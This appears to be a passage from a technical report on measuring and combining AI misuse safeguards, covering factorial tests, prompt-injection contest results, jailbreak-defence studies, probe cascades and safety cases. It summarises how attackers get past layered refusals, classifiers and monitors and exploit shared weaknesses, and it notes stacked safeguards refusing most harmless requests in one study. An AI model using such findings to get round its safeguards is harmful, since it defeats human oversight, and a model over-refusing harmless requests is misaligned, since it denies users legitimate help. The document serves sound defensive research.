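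These yes-or-no judgements are the authors' own, and they call the analysis exploratory. Two techniques that share a vulnerability could fail for the same reason, but the table doesn't show how likely that is. For a risk model, the table is most useful as a list of candidate shared causes whose probabilities someone still has to estimate.

For decades, software engineers have tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. In an experiment, Knight and Leveson found that independently written versions often failed on the same inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested the approach with twelve language models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three versions achieved 43% of the gain that independent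 failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the versions came from the same model. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt. Even versions that failed on different inputs sometimes had the same fault. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that extra versions can still help when failures are correlated, though less than they would if failures were independent.

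Alotaibi and Ahmed likewise say that correlation between safeguards shrinks the benefit of a second layer, but that some benefit remains as long as that layer stops anything the first lets through. In the example, the filter still stops 71% of the attempts that get past the refusal, compared with 90% without the shared weakness.

A different kind of safeguard also has to be good at the task. Yang's rules missed 6% of the harmful actions in areas they covered, but 53% in a set about cloud services and identity systems, which they didn't cover. If the rules backed up a judge in that area, about half of the harmful actions the judge missed would still get through, even if the two failed independently.

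Attackers can also make diverse safeguards fail together. Yang's test actions did not adapt to the safeguards, but someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, one attacker succeeded against the strongest safeguard 3% of the time and another succeeded 19% of the time, so a covariance measured against one attacker may be wrong for another.

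Each layer also blocks some legitimate requests. Here dependence has the opposite effect, because a stack refuses any request that at least one layer blocks. It therefore refuses more harmless requests when its layers block different ones than when they block the same ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate tests that their full stack would refuse 60% of a set of harmless requests, but it refused 83% when they ran it.

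## Measuring AI safeguards alone and in combination

The failure probabilities in the running example are invented, but a developer can measure them for real safeguards. The most informative way is a factorial test, in which testers switch the safeguards on and off in every combination and record how often attempts succeed under each one. Each combination is called an arm, so a test of two safeguards has four arms and a test of four has sixteen.

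Comparing the arm with no safeguards to the arms with one safeguard gives each safeguard's individual effect. Comparing the full stack to the arms with one safeguard missing gives each safeguard's total effect, and the remaining arms give the other interactions. Because the testers observe how often harm gets through each combination, the developer doesn't have to assume that the safeguards fail independently.

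Switching a safeguard off raises its failure probability to 1, a larger change than most proposals involve. To measure a proposed improvement, testers have to compare the present version with the improved one, so somebody has to build the improved version first.

### A four-arm test

Suppose testers try the refusal and the filter in all four arms, with these illustrative results:

| Safeguards switched on | Attempts that succeed |
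|---|---|
| Neither | 50% |
| Refusal only | 10% |
| Filter only | 5% |
| Both | 1% |

The refusal alone prevents harm in 40% of attempts and the filter alone in 45%. Together they prevent it in 49%, which is 36 percentage points less than the sum of 85%. This difference is the additive interaction, 0.50 − 0.10 − 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.36, and it means the two safeguards are substitutes.

The interaction between the refusal and the filter is large, but there is no sign that their failures are dependent. The refusal lets through 10/50 = 20% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, and the filter lets through 5/50 = 10%. If they failed independently, both would miss 2% of those attempts, which is 1% of all attempts. The testers observed 1%, so the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate is 1.

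This comparison requires the arm with neither safeguard. Without it, an analyst might multiply 10% by 5%, expect 0.5%, and conclude that the safeguards fail together twice as often as independent ones would. The apparent excess arises because half of all attempts fail even without safeguards, for example because the model's answer is useless.

With 1,000 attempts per arm, about ten succeed against both safeguards. The standard error of this 1% success rate is √(0.01 × 0.99/1,000) = 0.0031, or 0.3 percentage points. The additive interaction has a standard error of 0.02, so the test measures it well. The ratio is much less certain, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 2 if each arm uses different attempts and the sampling errors of all four arms are included.

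The refusal and the filter could therefore fail together twice as often as independent safeguards would, doubling the risk, and the test could miss it. The test would detect a true ratio of 1.5 only about a quarter of the time, a ratio of 2 about 70% of the time, and a ratio of 3 almost always. A ratio of 2 corresponds to a shared weakness that affects 2.7% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. That weakness would be hard to see in the additive interaction, which would rise only from 0.36 to 0.37.

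Estimating the ratio to within about 10% would take about 50,000 attempts per arm. Most of the uncertainty comes from the arm with both safeguards, so testers should run more attempts there. But even the best split of the same 4,000 attempts only narrows the interval to 0.57–1.76.

### Testing a layer on the attempts that reach it

Testers can estimate the joint failure rate more efficiently by collecting attempts that got past the refusal and running the filter on those. The probability that both fail is the refusal's failure rate multiplied by the filter's miss rate on what the refusal lets through. If testers collect 1,000 such attempts and the filter misses 10% of them, the standard error is about a tenth of the estimate, compared with almost a third for the 1% figure above. The method suits filters that testers can run on recorded outputs, but it works less well for a safeguard that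 changes what the attacker does next.

The filter's miss rate on all attempts is the wrong figure to use, and it can be either too high or too low. With the shared weakness described earlier, it was only about half the correct rate.

A public contest gave the opposite result. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes how 839 participants tried to make an AI email assistant send an unauthorised message. In the first phase, the defences missed about half of the submitted emails. But among emails that got the assistant to use its sending tool, they missed only about 17% (7,200 of 41,200), because emails that escaped detection were less likely to trigger the tool. A developer who used the overall miss rate would therefore overestimate the risk almost threefold. Part of the gap may come from pooling results for different models and defences.

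### Leaving out some combinations

A full factorial test runs every combination of safeguards, so it soon becomes too large as safeguards are added. Seven safeguards have 128 combinations, and fifteen have 32,768. In a fractional test, testers run only some of the combinations, and which ones they choose determines which effects they can separate.

Suppose the developer tests only the eight of the sixteen combinations that contain an even number of the four proposed improvements, which is a standard choice. To estimate the interaction between the refusal and the filter, an analyst compares the average risk when both or neither have been improved with the average when only one has. But in these eight combinations, both or neither of the refusal and the filter have been improved exactly when the same is true of monitoring and response. The comparison therefore estimates the sum of the refusal-filter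 and monitoring-response interactions.

In the running example, that sum is −0.0039. It combines +0.0007 for the refusal and the filter, which are substitutes, with −0.0046 for monitoring and response, which are complements. From the sum alone, the developer would learn that some pair is complementary, but would need to know how the system works to identify which one.

Another option is to test no improvements, all of them, each one alone, and all but each one in turn. This takes ten arms and gives every individual and total effect, but not the results for pairs.

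The results of the live contest in *LLMail-Inject* are harder to interpret because they come from even fewer arms. In the setting where attackers had to extract a figure from another email, 60%, 44%, 53% and 32% of the teams that tried succeeded against four defences used separately with GPT-4o-mini, and 17% succeeded against all the defences together. Abdelnabi and colleagues report no results for pairs of defences in this setting and no success rate without defences. If 64% of teams would have succeeded without any defences, independent defences would also give 17%. If every team would have succeeded, the defences failed together almost four times as often as independent defences would have.

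### Four detectors in every combination

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran four detectors on 25,323 emails that had made the assistant use its sending tool. They report the detection rate for each detector alone and for all eleven combinations, which makes this a full factorial test on attempts that had already got past the model.

One detector classifies the email's text, and another is a language model acting as a judge. The other two are versions of TaskTracker, which looks for a change in a model's internal activations after the model reads outside data. One uses the model Phi-3 and the other Phi-4. The text classifier missed 39.6% of the attacks, TaskTracker missed 23.9% with Phi-3 and 11.9% with Phi-4, and the judge missed 0.6%. The table compares the observed joint miss rates with the products of these individual rates.

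| Detectors | All miss, if independent | All miss, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier and TaskTracker (Phi-3) | 9.5% | 11.0% | 1.2 |
| Text classifier and TaskTracker (Phi-4) | 4.7% | 7.6% | 1.6 |
| Both versions of TaskTracker | 2.8% | 7.3% | 2.6 |
| Text classifier and both versions of TaskTracker | 1.1% | 4.4% | 3.9 |
| All four detectors | 0.007% | 0.2% | about 30 |

The two versions of TaskTracker are more dependent on each other than either is on the text classifier, as expected, since they use the same method. About 50 attacks got past all four detectors, compared with the two expected if the detectors' misses were independent. Because the published rates are rounded, the ratio of actual to expected misses could be anywhere from 20 to 40. Even so, the other three detectors caught about two thirds of the attacks that the judge missed.

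These ratios are less precise than the large number of attacks suggests, because teams often worked repeatedly on one setting and reused successful strategies. Participants also wrote their emails for the defences in the contest and could not adapt them to each of the sixteen combinations. The factorial test left out spotlighting, a defence that marks outside text so that the model can recognise it as data.

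### Stacks with more layers

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 15 safeguards that check or modify the user's prompt or check the model's output. They measured the average reduction in attack success across five attacks on two older models. The last column of the table shows the reduction calculated from the product of the fractions of attacks that each safeguard or pair lets through.

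| Safeguards | Reduction separately | Reduction together | If the fractions multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guards | 54.0% and 70.1% | 82.3% | 86.2% |
| Two output guards | 67.0% and 70.8% | 83.7% | 90.4% |
| The input pair with the output pair | 82.3% and 83.7% | 94.6% | 97.1% |

All three combinations performed worse than multiplication predicts. But multiplication is only a rough benchmark, because the figures are averages over different attacks, and an attack counted as successful if any of several tries worked.

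The order of the safeguards also mattered. Used alone, two safeguards that modify the prompt reduced attack success by 12.1% and 18.1%. Together they reduced it by 21.9% in one order and 30.5% in the other. A test that switches safeguards on and off in one fixed order would miss this difference, and so would a risk function that multiplies their failure probabilities.

Luo and Han reduced the number of arms by choosing good configurations at each stage and then combining them. They acknowledge that this could miss configurations that perform poorly separately but might work better together, which is the weakness of forward selection. They didn't test safety training, interventions during text generation, or methods that revise the output. They avoided the most advanced commercial models, partly because the attacks they used almost never succeeded against those models' internal safeguards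 in pilot runs. Outsiders generally can't switch these safeguards off, so only the developer or testers with special access can run the arms without them.

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, attackers searched for new prompts against each safeguard separately and then against stacks of safeguards. Six safeguards together let through 57% of harmful requests, compared with 65% for the strongest of the six alone. In the separate tests, 47% of requests got past each of the six. This figure underestimates the stack's failure rate partly because each separate test used different prompts, and partly because some safeguards change the input that later ones receive.

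Multiplying the six separate success rates would have given a much worse prediction of 14%. Attacks succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguards, and correcting for this baseline raises the prediction to 64%. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested only four of the 21 possible pairs of their seven safeguards. None of the four pairs let through fewer attacks than the stronger safeguard in the pair did alone.

### Classifier cascades and probes

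Developers also combine classifiers to save compute. In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute checks all traffic and sends suspicious cases to a second one that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this approach to early work on recognising objects in images. Harm gets through a cascade if the first classifier fails to pass a case on or the second fails to flag it. The two classifiers are therefore complements, like monitoring and response, whereas two classifiers that can each block an output are substitutes. A developer has to know which arrangement is in use before putting the measured rates into a risk function.

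*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to protect its Claude models. The first stage is a linear probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations and needs very little computation. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which combined the probe's score with that of a separate language model. The cascade flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal and needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design that used one large classifier. According to the paper, OpenAI's 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 describe a similar arrangement, in which a fast classifier first identifies the topic.

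One test compared the probe and two external classifiers, alone and in pairs, on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people tried to obtain dangerous information. The probe paired with the larger external classifier let through the fewest attacks, fewer than the two external classifiers together. The probe's scores also correlated less with the larger classifier's than the two external classifiers' scores did with each other.

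Every classifier and pair was set to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations, so the best pair did not do better simply by refusing more often. Each pair's weights were chosen on the same data used to evaluate it, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the best pair. Because the pair averages two scores, a risk model should treat it as one safeguard with a lower failure probability rather than as two layers.

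Cunningham and colleagues also compared four complete systems by paying people to look for serious vulnerabilities.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

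The last system has the lowest rate, but the counts are small. If it were as vulnerable as the first system, testers would still find such a small share of the vulnerabilities in it about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the test questions between campaigns. This comparison cannot show how much each component contributed, partly because testers did not attack the last system with only its probe or only its second stage switched on.

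### Safeguards built in during training

Testers cannot switch off a safeguard that is part of a model's training, so they need a separate model for each combination of safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on data filtered to remove text about potentially dangerous biology. They then gave some of the models circuit-breaking, a further training step that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Models with neither safeguard, only filtering, only circuit-breaking, or both made up the four arms of a factorial test.

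The models trained on filtered data still had little knowledge of these topics after up to 10,000 steps of further training on relevant text. Circuit-breaking alone wore off quickly, even when the further training was harmless. But the filtered models could use dangerous information if it appeared in their prompt, and adding circuit-breaking largely prevented this. No combination withstood both further training and dangerous information in the prompt at once.

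How these two safeguards interact depends on the attackers. If a fixed share of attackers uses each route, their effects add up, as they did for the separate filters on the website and the programming interface. If every attacker looks for whichever route is open, blocking only one route achieves little, so the safeguards are complements. A factorial test needs separate results for each threat, because an average over a fixed set of attacks would hide this difference.

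O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on documents containing false information about biology. They found no compelling evidence that this improved on filtering alone, and the training often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about the dangerous topics. All these results come from test questions, which measure knowledge, not how often misuse succeeds. The researchers did not combine their training methods with input filters, output filters or account monitoring.

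### How attackers make results out of date

A measured failure probability applies to the attackers in the test. In the second phase of *LLMail-Inject*, participants faced updated defences, including a blocklist that stopped close variants of earlier attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the same detectors on 3,688 successful attacks from that phase.

| Detector | Attacks missed, first phase | Attacks missed, second phase |
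|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 39.6% | 57.5% |
| TaskTracker (Phi-4) | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Language model judge | 0.6% | 3.5% |

The judge's miss rate rose almost sixfold, and TaskTracker overtook it. A developer who had dropped TaskTracker after the first phase, because the judge caught nearly everything, would have lost what became the better detector. Abdelnabi and colleagues report combinations only for the first phase, so it is unclear whether the detectors' dependence also changed. It could easily have changed, because attackers who face several safeguards at once keep using the attempts that get past all of them, which raises the joint failure rate.

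In the second phase, no submission succeeded against GPT-4o-mini with all the defences in place. But the organisers had changed the text classifier, TaskTracker, the judge and several other defences at the same time, so they could not tell which changes were responsible.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that many defences that perform well on a fixed set of attacks fail after small changes to those attacks. Google DeepMind therefore runs tests that adapt to each defence and repeats them as its Gemini models change. Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) also performed well against unfamiliar attacks in automated tests, but further testing by Cunningham and colleagues revealed two classes of weakness, which led to the newer designs.

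The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a step-by-step plan for such evaluations in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. In describing its own testing, AISI lists new ways to circumvent safeguards among the outside developments that matter. A developer should therefore record the attackers and the model and safeguard versions used for each estimate, and repeat the test when any of them changes. Replaying old attempts is an easy way to check whether an update has weakened a safeguard, but checking whether attackers have adapted requires new attempts.

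None of the combination tests described here switched account monitoring and a response team on and off, although these are the best pair to improve in the running example. Such a test would have to follow whole accounts over time instead of single attempts. Testing each safeguard alone would be misleading because neither prevents harm without the other, so both would appear worthless. Testers should therefore also record how often monitoring raises a flag and how often the team acts on a flag in time. The developer can get both failure probabilities from these rates, even when enforcement rarely prevents harm.

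## Applying the measures to an AI risk model or safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard and applies it to AI misuse. A developer can first argue that a model cannot help with serious harm. Once the model can, the developer has to argue that safeguards keep the risk tolerably low, so it matters how much each safeguard contributes.

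*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains that a risk model traces the chain of events from a hazard to the harm, while a safety case sets out an argument and can cite the model's estimates as evidence. A limited search of recent papers found no AI safety case that uses the DIM, joint importance or total-order importance. Two publications from 2025 show what an analyst could calculate and what is missing.

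### A safety case that credits safeguards as a set

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical developer. The case's main claim is that an AI assistant does not raise the risk of some large-scale harm above a threshold. The safeguards are refusal training, classifiers on inputs and outputs, identity checks, account bans, rewards for people who report jailbreaks (ways of getting past the safeguards), and daily updates that block known jailbreaks.

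The developer pays a red team to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how long each member needs to get past the safeguards. An "uplift model" converts these times into risk:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of misuse attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) is the distribution of the time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the probability of success after time t. Safeguards affect only p(t). If someone would reach a given chance of success after ten weeks with an unprotected assistant, and getting past the safeguards takes another five, they reach the same chance after fifteen. The uplift is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant. (The printed formula for R with no assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.)

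The main test runs all the safeguards except account bans together and produces one delay for the whole set, so an analyst can calculate their combined effect but not the share of any one safeguard. The analyst can separate out the effect of bans, because a second red team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the main results for every ban that would have occurred. Recalculating the risk without the added time shows what it would be with every safeguard except bans, and the difference is the total effect of bans. This probably understates their value, because the main red team also works more cautiously to avoid them. For the other safeguards, the developer would have to repeat the test with each one switched off in turn.

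The uplift model is not multilinear in the delays, so the expansion into joint importances does not end. Recalculating the risk for each bundle still works, as does the shortcut for total effects. But whether two delays are substitutes or complements depends on how patient the attackers are. In an invented example, an attempt takes 14 weeks with an unprotected assistant, and two safeguards each add four weeks.

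- If the number of people still trying halves every four weeks, each safeguard alone cuts the risk by 50% and both together cut it by 75%. They are substitutes.
- If everyone gives up after 20 weeks, neither safeguard achieves anything alone, because people finish in 18 weeks. Both together stop everyone, so they are complements.

Experts have to estimate f(t), so an analyst should check whether the best bundle changes under other plausible distributions.

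### Testing a claim against the loss of a safeguard

The safety case also depends on the safeguards staying effective. Clymer and colleagues simulate a jailbreak that suddenly defeats all of them. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, and the developer has promised to correct dangerous deployments within one month.

A reviewer can ask the same question about each layer separately, which applies risk achievement worth (RAW) to a threshold. Suppose the developer in the running example claims that no more than 5% of misuse attempts succeed (the example's numbers are illustrative).

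| Plan | Present Q | Q if refusal is lost | Q if filter is lost | Q if enforcement is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No improvements | 2.0% | 9.9% | 19.8% | 2.0% |
| Better refusal and filter | 1.0% | 6.9% | 13.9% | 1.0% |
| Better monitoring and response | 0.4% | 1.9% | 3.8% | 2.0% |

All three plans meet the claim when every layer works. Only better monitoring and response would keep the risk below 5% if any one layer failed. If a single jailbreak defeated both the refusal and the filter, 19% of attempts would succeed even under that plan, compared with 99% under the other two.

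### Cyber risk models that leave safeguards out

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models built at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They cover scenarios ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage per success. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of the attack's steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. Experts estimate each step's probability assuming that the previous step succeeded.

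These models leave out AI safeguards and any new defences by the targets. The researchers assume that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities, since determined people could still jailbreak leading AI models. They suggest adding AI safeguards later through a single factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access, which would again credit the safeguards as a set.

Murray and colleagues divide the rise in risk among the four main factors by calculating Shapley values on the logarithm of risk. Logarithms turn a product into a sum, which removes the interactions. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers and multiplies their success probability by 1.5, the risk triples.

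| Factor | Share on the log scale | Individual share | Total-order importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 63% | 50% | 75% |
| Probability of success | 37% | 25% | 50% |

Like other Shapley shares, the log shares divide credit for the increase among the factors but don't measure the effect of an intervention. Keeping the number of attackers at its old level would prevent 75% of the increase, although that factor's log share is 63%. All three columns rank the factors in the same order, as they always do when every factor in a product rises.

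Rankings can reverse where the models contain steps that the attacker can complete with either of two techniques. If the techniques succeed independently with probabilities x and y, the attacker completes the step with probability x + y − xy. Defences against the two techniques are complements, because blocking only one leaves the other open, while defences at different steps are substitutes, because the attacker needs every step.

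To rank AI safeguards, an analyst could replace the single access factor with a risk function like the one in the running example. The new factor should multiply only the additional risk from AI, because an attacker whom the AI refuses can still attack without it. The analyst also needs to convert Q, the probability that one attempt succeeds, into a probability for each attacker. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − Q)¹⁰⁰.

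| Plan | Q per attempt | Probability that the attacker gets access | Cut in that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvements | 0.0198 | 86% | – |
| Better refusal and filter | 0.0097 | 62% | 28% |
| Better monitoring and response | 0.0038 | 32% | 63% |

Per attempt, the cuts were 51% and 81%. The order of the plans stays the same because the probability of access always rises with Q, but both plans help less against persistent attackers. This calculation leaves out the benefit of banning an account before its owner has made 100 attempts.

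### Why the measures work on Bayesian networks

SaferAI's models are Bayesian networks, which consist of variables joined by arrows, usually from causes to effects. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the variables that point to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to judge whether an AI system's risk crosses a threshold. In that proposal, safeguards and other defences are represented separately in the network, which would let an analyst change one at a time. But researchers would still have to build the network and estimate many variables.

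The analyst finds the probability of an outcome by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of states in which it occurs. Each combination's probability is a product of one entry from each table. No entry is multiplied by itself, so the outcome's probability is multilinear in the table entries, like the risk function of a fault tree. The same formulas therefore give the individual effects, total effects and joint importances, even if the variables are dependent. For example, the refusal and the filter are dependent because they share a weakness, which would be a variable with arrows to both.

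An example is the small belief network that Borgonovo and Smith used to show that the direction of a change matters. In it, A influences both B and C, and the probability of observing B and C together is

f = x₁x₂x₃ + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)x₄

where x₁ = 0.6 is the probability of A, x₂ = 0.2 determines how B depends on A, and x₃ = 0.2 and x₄ = 0.85 are the probabilities of C with and without A. Raising all four by 0.1 lowers f from 0.296 to 0.2625, a change of −0.0335.

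| Parameter | Individual effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −0.0640 | −0.0575 |
| x₂ | −0.0220 | −0.0075 |
| x₃ | +0.0120 | +0.0210 |
| x₄ | +0.0320 | +0.0210 |

The individual effects sum to −0.042, or 125% of the actual change. Interactions also change the ranking. By individual effect size, x₂ is third, but by total effect it is last, and x₃ and x₄ tie.

The percentage is different when all four parameters fall by 0.1. The product of two changes is positive whether both are increases or both are decreases, so the pair interactions add 0.0065 to f in either case, making the rise in f larger and the fall smaller.

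The formulas need care in two situations. If the analyst wants a conditional probability, such as the chance of harm given that monitoring has raised a flag, the result is one multilinear function divided by another, and the expansion no longer ends. If the same parameter appears in several tables, the result may contain that parameter squared. In either case, the analyst can still recalculate the whole network for each bundle.

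Networks also have practical limits. A variable with ten two-state causes needs a table with 1,024 rows. A standard network can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers who respond to safeguards and developers who respond in turn.

### Ranking doubts about the argument itself

The measures can also be applied to the argument in a safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of a case about cyber misuse that had seven components, all of which had to hold. Being 95% confident in the overall claim required 99.3% confidence in each component. In a fault tree, the top event would be the failure of the argument, connected by an OR gate to the failure of each component.

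Removing doubts from such a chain is complementary, meaning that removing several together raises confidence by more than the sum of their individual effects. The difference is large when confidence is low. With 90% confidence in each of seven independent components, overall confidence is 48%. Completely resolving one doubt adds 5.3 percentage points, so the seven individual effects sum to 37 points, while resolving all seven together adds 52.

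Barrett and colleagues propose that developers decide which doubts to investigate first by considering, among other things, how much each doubt could affect confidence in the main claim and how much work resolving it would take. This comes close to an importance measure. If a developer plans to resolve several doubts together, it should also compare sets of doubts.

### The order of work

An analyst could proceed as follows:

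1. Define the harm, the attackers, the proposed improvements and the budget. Decide whether the risk is per attempt, per attacker or per year.
2. Write the risk function with each safeguard as a separate event, and add any cause that could defeat several safeguards at once.
3. Estimate the present and proposed failure probabilities against the same attackers, using combination tests where possible.
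4. Calculate the present risk, the risk after all the changes, and every individual and total effect.
5. Recalculate the risk for every affordable bundle, or for the most promising ones if there are too many.
6. Repeat the comparison with other plausible inputs and other assumptions about dependence, and record when the best bundle changes.
7. Give the results to the people who will make the decision, together with the claim in the safety case that they support.

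In step 3, the analyst should use best estimates to rank safeguards, even though a safety case usually calls for cautious ones. Suppose a cautious analyst assumes that the response team never acts in time. In the running example this raises the estimated risk by only 1%, from 0.0198 to 0.02, which hardly matters for a claim about the overall risk. But it reduces the importance of monitoring to zero.

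Borgonovo and Smith suggest answering three questions when presenting the results: whether interactions or individual effects drive the change, whether each input raises or lowers the risk, and which inputs matter most. A reviewer also needs enough detail to repeat the calculation. The next table lists what the report should contain and gives the entries for the running example.

| Item | Entry for the running example |
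|---|---|
| Risk function and unit | Q = ab(d + r − dr), per attempt, calculated exactly |
| Size and direction of each change | Refusal failures fall from 0.2 to 0.14, filter misses from 0.1 to 0.07, monitoring and response failures from 0.9 to 0.1 each |
| Individual effects (cuts in risk) | 0.00594 each for refusal and filter, 0.0016 each for monitoring and response |
| Total effects (cuts in risk) | 0.0008 each for refusal and filter, 0.0071 each for monitoring and response |
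| Pair scores | Monitoring and response 80.8%, refusal and filter 51.0%, mixed pairs 35.7% |
| Dependence assumptions | Independent failures. With a 5% weakness shared by refusal and filter, the pair scores are 80.8%, 14.0% and 15.7% |
| Uncertainty | Monitoring and response remain the best pair if their failure rates end at 28% or less instead of 10% |

A report that gives only a ranked list would leave out most of this.

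### The objection about false precision

Critics can object that such tables suggest far more precision than the data on AI allow. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, some of whom doubted that the available data justify complex models. More detail can give "a false sense of accuracy" when the inputs are poor. Most current models assume, usually without justification, that their parameters are independent, but even a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated. Analysts also cannot check predictions of catastrophes against outcomes, because the catastrophes have not happened.

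The published models support this objection. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Human experts and simulated experts (language models playing that role) both assessed one scenario, and the humans' estimates of the increase in risk were in places more than ten times as high. The other eight scenarios rely on the simulated experts. In two of those eight, the AI systems of the time appeared to reduce the risk, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates.

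A ranking can be reliable even when the numbers behind it are not. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the same interventions in the same order. In the running example, the best pair does not depend on the present failure rates of the refusal and the filter, as long as the proposals would reduce each by 30%. If the estimates of both rates were five times too low, the estimate of Q would be 25 times too low, but each pair would still cut Q by the same percentage as before. Monitoring and response remain the best pair unless enforcement already works more than about 61% of the time, and the example assumes 1%.

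A second reply is that the calculation tests the structure of the argument, because the analyst must state which failures are sufficient for harm and which safeguards rely on each other. Critics can then see exactly where they disagree. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, but concluded that trying to do so can improve a safety case. The workshop participants also suggested checking whether the importance ranking stays the same when different experts supply the inputs. A stable ranking would show that the model is internally coherent, but not that it is accurate.

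These replies justify using the measures for comparisons, but stable rankings can still be wrong. If every analyst assumes that the refusal and the filter fail independently, they will all rank that pair second, whatever failure rates they enter. But it can be the worst pair if the two safeguards share a weakness. Changing the inputs would never reveal this, so analysts also need to compare models with different structures, as Jackson and colleagues recommend. A claim that the risk is below a threshold needs even stronger evidence, because it depends on the size of Q, not just the order of the options.

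George Apostolakis, who developed the DIM with Borgonovo, took a similar view of nuclear plants. According to Borgonovo, he held that quantitative results should not be the only basis for deciding how much a component matters to safety, and that a panel of experts should review them. For the four safeguards, such a panel would need to judge whether a disguise that gets past the refusal and the filter would also get past the monitoring, because the best investment depends on the answer.
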